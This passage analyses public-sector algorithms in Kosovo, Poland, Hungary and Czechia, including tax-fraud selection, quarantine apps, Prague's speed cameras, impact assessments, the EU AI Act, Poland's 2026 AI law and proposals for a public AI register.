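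Kosovo's tax administration uses a model to estimate which businesses are more likely to commit tax fraud, and a central unit uses the results to plan inspections across the country. The administration introduced the model in 2015 with help from tax experts funded by USAID, the American aid agency. The model began with 20 to 30 parameters. The administration reviews them and adds more every year, and by 2021 there were more than 150. The model selected over 70% of inspections.

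A false alarm does less direct harm here than in Świdnik or the Covid-aid programme, provided the inspector keeps an open mind, because an inspection comes before any demand for money. Inspections also produce the evidence needed to measure the algorithm's accuracy, but Škop and colleagues found no procedure for measuring it, and the administration does not give outsiders access to the algorithm.

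More parameters don't necessarily make a model more accurate. Suppose each parameter has a 1% chance of raising a warning about an honest business, independently of the others. With 25 parameters, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. With 150, it is about 78%. A sensible model would weigh the warnings together instead of acting on any single one, but its accuracy would then depend on the weights, which outsiders can't see.

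The model may also reinforce its own assumptions. If the administration updates the parameters using only inspections that the model selected, it will learn little about fraud in businesses rated as safe. It could avoid this by picking a small share of inspections at random and comparing how much fraud each method finds. The roughly 30% of inspections not selected by the model could serve as a rough comparison, but not if officials choose them because they already suspect those businesses.

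### Two quarantine apps

Poland and Hungary both introduced apps in 2020 to check that people in quarantine were at home.

| | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Compulsory | Voluntary, with lower fines for users who broke quarantine |
| Not covered | Visually impaired people and those who declared that they had no suitable phone or mobile service | Foreign citizens, minors and people without a Hungarian mobile number |
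| Check | Selfie and location within 20 minutes of a notification | Selfies on request, at random intervals |
| Developer | The start-up TakeTask, with the Ministry of Digital Affairs | Asura Technologies, which offered the state a free licence |
| Security testing | Three days, according to media reports | An audit by the National Institute for Cyber Defence |

Users of Poland's quarantine app first completed a task at their quarantine address. The app then sent notifications at intervals, and each time users had 20 minutes to confirm they were there, take a selfie and finish the task. The app read the phone's GPS location when they confirmed. Falsely declaring that one had no suitable phone was a criminal offence. People could also use the app to ask a social assistance centre for meals, groceries or psychological help.

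A missed check doesn't prove that someone went out, because they may have been asleep or their phone may have run out of battery. People could also go out without missing a check if they stayed within 20 minutes of home. A shorter limit would catch more of them but cause more false alarms.

Checks of this kind are better at detecting repeated outings than single ones. Suppose an app makes three requests at random times during 14 waking hours, and the user spends two of those hours too far away to respond properly. The chance that at least one request falls in those two hours is 1 − (12/14)³, or about 37%. If the user does this every day for ten days, the chance of missing at least one request rises to about 99%.

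Asura itself took the idea to the Hungarian government and had a product five weeks after first having it. The state kept the personal data, but Asura operated the app, which was connected to the state's electronic health database. The government offered app users a lower fine as an incentive, which was odd because it only benefited people who broke the rules. It was also unfair to foreign residents, because even those with permanent residency couldn't use the app and so presumably couldn't get the lower fine.

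The app probably never became as widespread as planned. There were restrictions on who could use it, and some people were reluctant to send selfies to the government. During the second wave, the authorities also fell so far behind that people often received their official quarantine decision after the quarantine had ended.

### Prague's cameras and the person who reviews the fine

Prague has more than 60 speed-measuring devices. About 20 use radar, and the other 40 or so use induction loops in the road to time a car between two points and calculate its average speed. The system leads to around 300,000 fines a year. The car's owner pays 600 Czech crowns (about €25) for exceeding the limit by less than 20 km/h and 1,000 crowns for exceeding it by 20 to 40 km/h. Faster cases get an individual decision. According to Škop and colleagues, a member of the municipal police reviews every decision.

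That makes about 820 fines a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time officers. The city can easily afford this, since 300,000 fines at the lowest rate come to 180 million crowns. The number of fines alone therefore doesn't show that the review is a sham. But spending ten seconds on each photograph would take only half of one officer's time, and the survey doesn't include how many officers do the work or how often they reject a case.

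A minute is long enough to see whether the number plate is legible and whether a second car is in the picture, but some errors don't show in the photograph. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover 500 metres. If the clocks at the two ends disagreed by four seconds, the system could record 56 km/h, and the photographs would still show the right car. Drivers depend on the legally required verification of the devices to prevent this.

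Courts have also thrown out cases because the photograph showed several cars or a tree hid the car. If an officer reviewed every fine, an officer must have approved these. A few such mistakes among 300,000 fines are unsurprising, but reviewers are there to catch errors that are visible in the photograph.

An officer who sees only the cases the system produces can't notice the missing ones. According to media reports, some local politicians' vehicles were on an exemption list. Škop and colleagues describe no verified problems with the system's fairness, but reviewing the fines alone would not reveal such exemptions. Someone would have to compare the fines with the raw measurements.

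Officials tend to defer to software even when they have the power to overrule it. Sawicki (2025), in *The Role of Decision-Making Algorithms in Public Administration*, calls this automation bias and describes human oversight as often superficial or non-existent. In Polish job centres, for example, a program sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Mileszyk and Tarkowski reported that staff could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. It is hard to believe that a program relying on a questionnaire was right 99% of the time, since two experienced advisers would probably disagree more often than that. The government scrapped the system in December 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected to it, mainly on formal grounds.

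A low rejection rate is therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof. Prague could test its reviewers by mixing in photographs with known faults, such as an obscured car, and counting how many the officers reject. If the officers approved most of the faulty photographs, the review would be a formality, however long it took. Reviewers also need something to check the software's output against. The officers have the photographs, but a PFR employee who receives only a negative recommendation from the CBA has no such evidence.

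The EU Court of Justice dealt with this kind of reliance in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. The court held that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result properly, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the lender generally would not know how the agency had reached the score.

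The ruling came after all three editions of the survey, and it weakens the first edition's view that a "human factor" usually makes Article 22 irrelevant. Whether the article applies depends on how much the person relies on the software. The ruling concerned a lender using another company's score, so it doesn't directly settle cases like Prague's, where a police officer reviews a measurement. Sawicki points out that even where Article 22 does apply, it spells out a right to human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent. It doesn't define the safeguards for decisions authorised by national law, the usual basis for public authorities.

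PFR's reliance on the CBA resembles the lender's reliance on SCHUFA, but a firm that wanted to use the ruling would have to show that software produced the CBA's recommendation, which the CBA's secrecy makes very difficult. Article 22 also protects people, not companies, so at most it would help sole traders. And the CBA could argue that its work falls under the EU's separate rules on police data.

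## The recommendations on disclosure, impact assessment and oversight

All three editions of *alGOVrithms* recommend ways to make government software easier to check and challenge. The 2021 edition makes eight recommendations: a regulator, training for civil servants, a legal framework for trustworthy algorithms, support for NGOs and academics who monitor algorithms, public debate, an expert group, sharing of good practice between agencies, and national standards for buying and auditing software.

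The list that ePaństwo compiled and IDFI published in May 2019 also had eight items. The 2021 list recommends stronger institutions than the 2019 list did, but gives citizens less to demand from them.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A coordination body in government and compulsory outside audits | A new regulator that audits and reports yearly, plus an expert group | A role for NGOs and independent auditors everywhere, and an independent oversight body for Czechia |
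| Source code | Open access | No demand | Open source in principle, and a legal duty to publish for Poland |
| Purchasing | Transparency clauses in contracts | Tender notices that state data and purpose, and limits on trade secrecy | For Poland, early publication of plans to build or buy systems |
| Impact assessment | A separate item | No separate item | Evaluation from the planning stage everywhere, and a compulsory assessment for Poland |
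| Review and remedy | A separate item | No separate item | Public information on how to complain |

In 2019 the coordination body was meant to fill a gap in knowledge, since even prime ministers' offices did not know that institutions under them were using algorithms. By 2021 Škop and colleagues wanted a new public body in each country to inform the public, monitor and audit algorithms, and report every year on their use and possible abuses. The expert group would only advise. Every institution using ICT would also have at least two people trained in algorithms and AI.

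The 2021 programme was bigger than the 2019 list, but its auditor would have been less independent, as part of the government. The 2019 list had called for compulsory audits by external and independent bodies. The 2021 demand for training was also very broad, since practically every public office uses ICT. *Dobre standardy w zarządzaniu systemami sztucznej inteligencji i automatycznego podejmowania decyzji* (Siwanowicz-Suska, Kajalidis and Macyszyn, 2022), a later set of standards from the same foundation, asks for one trained person, and only in institutions whose systems affect citizens. The foundation had by then changed its name from ePaństwo to Moje Państwo.

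The 2021 recommendations on disclosure replaced the demand for source code with rules for purchasing. A tender notice would state the tool's purpose, the data it processes and what the supplier has to disclose, so that trade secrecy could not stop an authority from explaining how the tool affects people's rights. This would help in cases like Prague's, where the company that supplies the city's speed cameras owns the code and the contract did not mention algorithms.

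Good purchasing rules would probably help more people than published code, which few citizens can read. But the two demands are compatible, and the third edition brought back the demand for code. For Poland, Škop and colleagues now wanted a law requiring authorities to publish both the description and the source code, with exceptions only for strictly defined cases such as security or business confidentiality.

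An algorithmic impact assessment is a written study of a system's purpose, data, risks and affected groups, made before anyone uses the system. alGOVrithms 2.0 mentioned such assessments only in the summary, as something governments were promising in their AI strategies, and in the Polish chapter. Its list of recommendations included neither impact assessments nor the remedy system, although the Polish chapter still called the remedy system "our recommendation". The list was also addressed to Kosovo and North Macedonia, which had no AI policy like Poland's new one, so even if Poland's policy was thought to have taken care of both, that would not explain the omission.

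### What Poland promised in 2021

The policy that the Polish government accepted in January 2021 set goals for 2023, 2027 and later years. By the end of 2023, the government was to develop rules on transparency, auditing and accountability for algorithms in public administration. Public bodies would have to assess a system themselves before using it. They would define the problem and identify who was responsible for the system, what errors it might make (including bias) and what they had done about those errors. The government would also write a template for explaining AI-assisted decisions and how to appeal against them.

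ePaństwo had taken part in the consultation, and the policy included some of its ideas. The Polish chapter of the 2021 report was hopeful but careful, and corrected itself in mid-sentence to say that the government had committed to some recommendations, not carried them out.

Two years later, in March 2023, Škop and colleagues concluded from interviews and the available data that the work either had not started or would be late. The deadline was still nine months away, so this conclusion was provisional. But the digital affairs minister, who coordinated the policy, told them he kept no list of decision-support programs in public bodies, "even in working form". Without such a list, the government could not check whether the programs had been assessed. The minister also did not know whether anyone else recorded errors or rights violations that the programs had caused. The justice ministry kept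 no such records for courts and prosecutors either.

The digital affairs minister also said no legislative work was planned until the EU had settled the wording of its AI Act. Waiting made some sense for AI, because a national law might soon have needed rewriting. But the pending act was a poor reason to delay rules for simpler software, which it would not cover.

The government has since worked on an AI policy running to 2030. PTI (2025), a Polish association of IT professionals, gave an opinion on it, as did Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska (2026), a group that campaigns for access to public information, in May 2026. Watchdog Polska argued that declarations about transparency and trust would remain largely unverifiable without a public register of AI and a duty to label its use in official decisions.

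### Two templates for an impact assessment

According to the 2021 report, ePaństwo and the Jagiellonian Club, a Polish think tank, had already prepared their own impact assessment template, which was ready for testing in the public sector. Moje Państwo published a fuller template in February 2023, Siwanowicz-Suska, Kajalidis and Paszcza's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. It may well have been developed from the first, since Bartosz Paszcza had earlier worked with Mileszyk and Tarkowski on *AlgoPolska* (2019), a report on automated decisions that the Jagiellonian Club published with Centrum Cyfrowe.

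The 2023 template covers both AI and simpler automated systems. An official first fills in a form. Some of the questions are routine, such as the legal basis and the sources of personal data, but others could stop a bad project:

- Has the institution tried to solve the problem without automation, and why did that fail?
- Can it reverse the effects of the system's decisions?
- Does the person supervising the system have the authority to challenge its decision?
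- Is any risk so unacceptable that the institution should abandon the system?

The official then assigns the system to one of three levels, according to its effect on rights, health, economic interests and the environment. Software that distributes citizens' requests among officials by time and workload is an example of the lowest level. Automatic fines from traffic cameras are at the middle level, and software that interprets medical images is at the highest. Higher levels bring stricter duties. At the highest level, at least two people or institutions have to audit the system and publish the results, and a human has to make the final decision.

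Court software shows how hard it can be to choose a level. Poland's case-allocation system affects the right to a fair trial, which should put it above the lowest level, but an official might put it there because it, too, distributes work by workload. The official would have to consider how a wrong allocation affects a litigant as well as how simple the program is.

A bigger weakness is that the institution that wants the system also fills in the form. Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues would prefer an independent public body to fill it in, but no specialised body existed. They recommend publishing the completed forms, which would at least let outsiders challenge implausible answers.

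An assessment also has to cover more than the software's accuracy. The foundation's 2022 standards describe a system in Thailand that detected eye disease very accurately but led to worse care, because it created a backlog of referred patients who had to travel across the country for further examination. The standards therefore recommend publishing a separate document on whether AI or automation suits the problem.

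### The AI Act and Poland's new law

When Moje Państwo published its template, the EU's AI Act was still a draft that placed the main assessment duty on suppliers. A public body that bought a system could have relied on the manufacturer's assessment. Siwanowicz-Suska and colleagues objected that a supplier can't foresee everything that happens once an authority uses the system on people.

The final act, adopted in 2024, largely meets this objection. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using most high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. They have to describe who could be harmed and how, how humans will oversee the system, and how people can complain. They also have to register their use of these systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Entries about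 policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. Poland's promise of assessments by the end of 2023 was therefore more ambitious than the EU timetable, at least on paper.

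Poland passed its implementing law on 3 July 2026. Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) sets up a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, which checks compliance, rules on violations and keeps a register of complaints. According to TVP Info's report on the bill, citizens can complain to the commission, which can inspect institutions as well as companies.

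This is the closest Poland has come to the regulator that the 2021 report wanted, but it differs in important ways:

- **It covers only AI.** The law takes its definition from the EU act.
- **It also promotes AI.** Its tasks include supporting innovation and competitiveness. Every year it has to publish examples of good practice from companies and public bodies, whereas the 2021 authors wanted a yearly report that included abuses.
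- **It doesn't supervise the secret services.** The law exempts national-security matters involving the special services, a group that has included the CBA. The prime minister or a coordinating minister checks how those services use AI. A secret anti-fraud system like the one used for Covid aid could therefore stay out of the commission's reach.

The law also lets an organisation pay 150 zlotys for the commission's opinion on how the rules apply to it. The organisation has to include its own view, and if the commission doesn't answer within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases, the law treats that view as the commission's opinion. An authority could use this procedure to ask whether its software counts as AI, and if the commission missed the deadline, the authority's own answer would stand. The commission can later correct a wrong opinion, and it has to publish its opinions with identifying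 details removed.

### Does the AI Act miss the systems in the survey?

Škop and colleagues warned in 2021 that most government algorithms were much simpler than AI, so AI rules might leave the problems unsolved. The AI Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Applying the act to systems from the 2021 and 2023 editions gives roughly this result:

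| System | What it does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Polish court allocation | Follows written rules and draws a random number | Not AI |
| Hungarian maternity benefit | Checks claims against fixed legal conditions | Not AI |
| Świdnik waste fees | Compares records | Probably not AI |
| Prague speed cameras | Measure speed and read number plates | Partly AI, but probably not high-risk |
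| Hungarian tax selection (RADAR) | Uses commercial AI software to detect fraud | AI, but probably not high-risk |
| Face recognition at Prague airport | Compares everyone's face with a police database | AI, and either high-risk or prohibited |

The warning was largely right. Only the airport system would clearly trigger the strictest rules, and if it were allowed, it would be registered in the non-public part of the database.

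The Hungarian benefit system comes closest to deciding without a human. Hungarian law allows automatic decisions if an act or decree permits them, the authority has all the data, the decision needs no deliberation and there is no opposing party. These conditions favour simple software, so the systems allowed to decide alone are the most likely to fall outside the AI Act. That may be reasonable for a program that only checks whether a document is present, but simple programs can still contain a wrong date or income limit, and a single mistake can affect thousands of claims.

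The warning needs two qualifications. Some systems built on human-written knowledge count as AI because they draw inferences from it. The GDPR also applies to personal data whatever the technology, so a person still has rights under it when a simple program rejects their claim. But the duty to assess and register systems in advance mostly does not apply to rule-based ones.

Lawmakers could close this gap without classifying every system as AI. According to the foundation's 2022 standards, France requires public agencies to list their main algorithmic decision-making tools and publish the rules those tools follow. Amsterdam keeps a register that covers automated decision systems as well as AI.

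### What a public register would need

Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska has tried to show the Polish state what a public AI register could look like. In summer 2025 it asked 5,480 institutions that perform public tasks whether they used AI. *Wiemy, jak stworzyć publiczny rejestr AI. Teraz czas na działanie państwa* (2026) reports that 74% replied and that 9% of those, about 365 institutions, said yes. The overall share would be about 7% if none of the institutions that did not reply used AI, and about 33% if all of them did. The true figure could be outside this range, because some institutions had tools that could analyse data, sort cases or support decisions but did not regard them as AI.

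The group's model register, presented in December 2026, draws on a separate study of selected institutions. It shows which institution uses a tool, what for, who supplied it, and what the institution disclosed about costs, risks and how the tool works. The data are from 2025, and the group doesn't claim the list is complete or up to date. The group wants the state to take over the register.

In July 2026 the group had asked a parliamentary committee for three measures: a register of how authorities use AI in procedures leading to decisions, labels on official documents that link to the register, and a ban on undisclosed AI in those procedures. The labels may be the most useful measure because they would inform people who had no idea that software was involved, while a register helps those who already suspect it. The group wants disclosure even where an official formally makes the decision,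 which would cover much of the AI use that authorities describe as mere support.

Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska also argues that a technology's effect on citizens matters more than what an office calls it. This is a good argument for including rule-based systems, but the organization's own demands are about AI. If the state adopted them as written, an office could exempt a program by classifying it as ordinary software. The project's older definition, which covers automated selection and filtering, would largely prevent this.

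Compiling a register need not be expensive where the state already has a list. According to the 2023 edition, Hungary has a catalogue of all government software, but with few exceptions only public bodies can see it. The government could publish the entries for programs that affect citizens and withhold sensitive technical details.

### The case for secrecy

Authorities have given several reasons for withholding information about their software. North Macedonia's procurement bureau cited security when it restricted access to its source code to its own staff and the company maintaining it. Kosovo's tax administration said its work was too sensitive to be fully open. In Czechia, authorities generally don't own the copyright to the code, and Slovakia's Judicial Council told researchers in 2019 that it did not have the code for its own tool.

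Disclosure can make some systems easier to evade. Suppose an anti-fraud program flags any firm that claims more than 20,000 zlotys per employee. If the limit were public, a dishonest firm could claim 19,900. The authority could still disclose that it compares claims with staff numbers, where the data come from and how a firm can correct them. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a random draw, because knowing the rules doesn't reveal which number will come up.

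In 2023, Škop and colleagues discussed a planned Polish debt-collection system that might automatically block bank accounts. They agreed that authorities could restrict information that would help dishonest taxpayers cheat, as long as specialised outside experts could examine the whole system. This is better than demanding all source code from everyone, but it works only if the experts don't depend on the authority and can publish their conclusions.

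Security can also justify a delay in publishing code while someone fixes its weaknesses. It hardly justifies hiding a program's purpose or error rate.

Authorities mostly create copyright problems for themselves when they sign contracts. Hungary did not buy the source code of a central surveillance-camera database in 2015, so the state lost transparency and bargaining power, and only one company can now develop the system further. The 2022 standards recommend Amsterdam's standard contract terms as a model. These terms require suppliers to provide the code needed for an audit, a description of the system's purpose and design choices, and enough information to explain individual results. The Moje Państwo Foundation had also published guidelines for buying such systems, *AI and Automatic Decision Making in Public Procurement* (2021).

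The EU Court of Justice limited the use of trade secrecy in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A company that claims this information is a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

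The ruling doesn't give people a right to source code. The court said that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, because the person has to be able to understand it. It may be more useful to say how different data would have changed the result. This supports the 2021 report's emphasis on explaining a tool's effects over publishing its code, at least for the person concerned. An auditor looking for errors that affect thousands of people would still need the code.

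The right also has limits in the public sector. It belongs to the person concerned, so an NGO like ePaństwo can't use it to investigate a system in general. It covers automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, but according to *Checklista RODO dla AI*, guidance from Poland's data protection authority (UODO), an official has to issue every administrative decision. A Polish authority could therefore argue that its software doesn't make decisions, although the court's earlier SCHUFA ruling makes this harder to argue if the official relies heavily on the software's result. C-203/22 was about a company's trade secrets, so it doesn't settle what happens when an authority like the CBA refuses on national security grounds.

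Explanations after a decision also come too late for someone who wants to know how an authority will use their data. *Rozwój AI a obowiązki RODO w zakresie treści klauzul informacyjnych*, an article on Polish public administration, distinguishes between disclosure duties under the GDPR, the AI Act and Poland's administrative procedure code. It argues that disclosure during a case can't replace the notice that the GDPR requires beforehand. For a benefit claim, the authority would have to explain the software's logic when it collects the applicant's data, which gives the applicant a chance to correct a mistake before the software uses the data.
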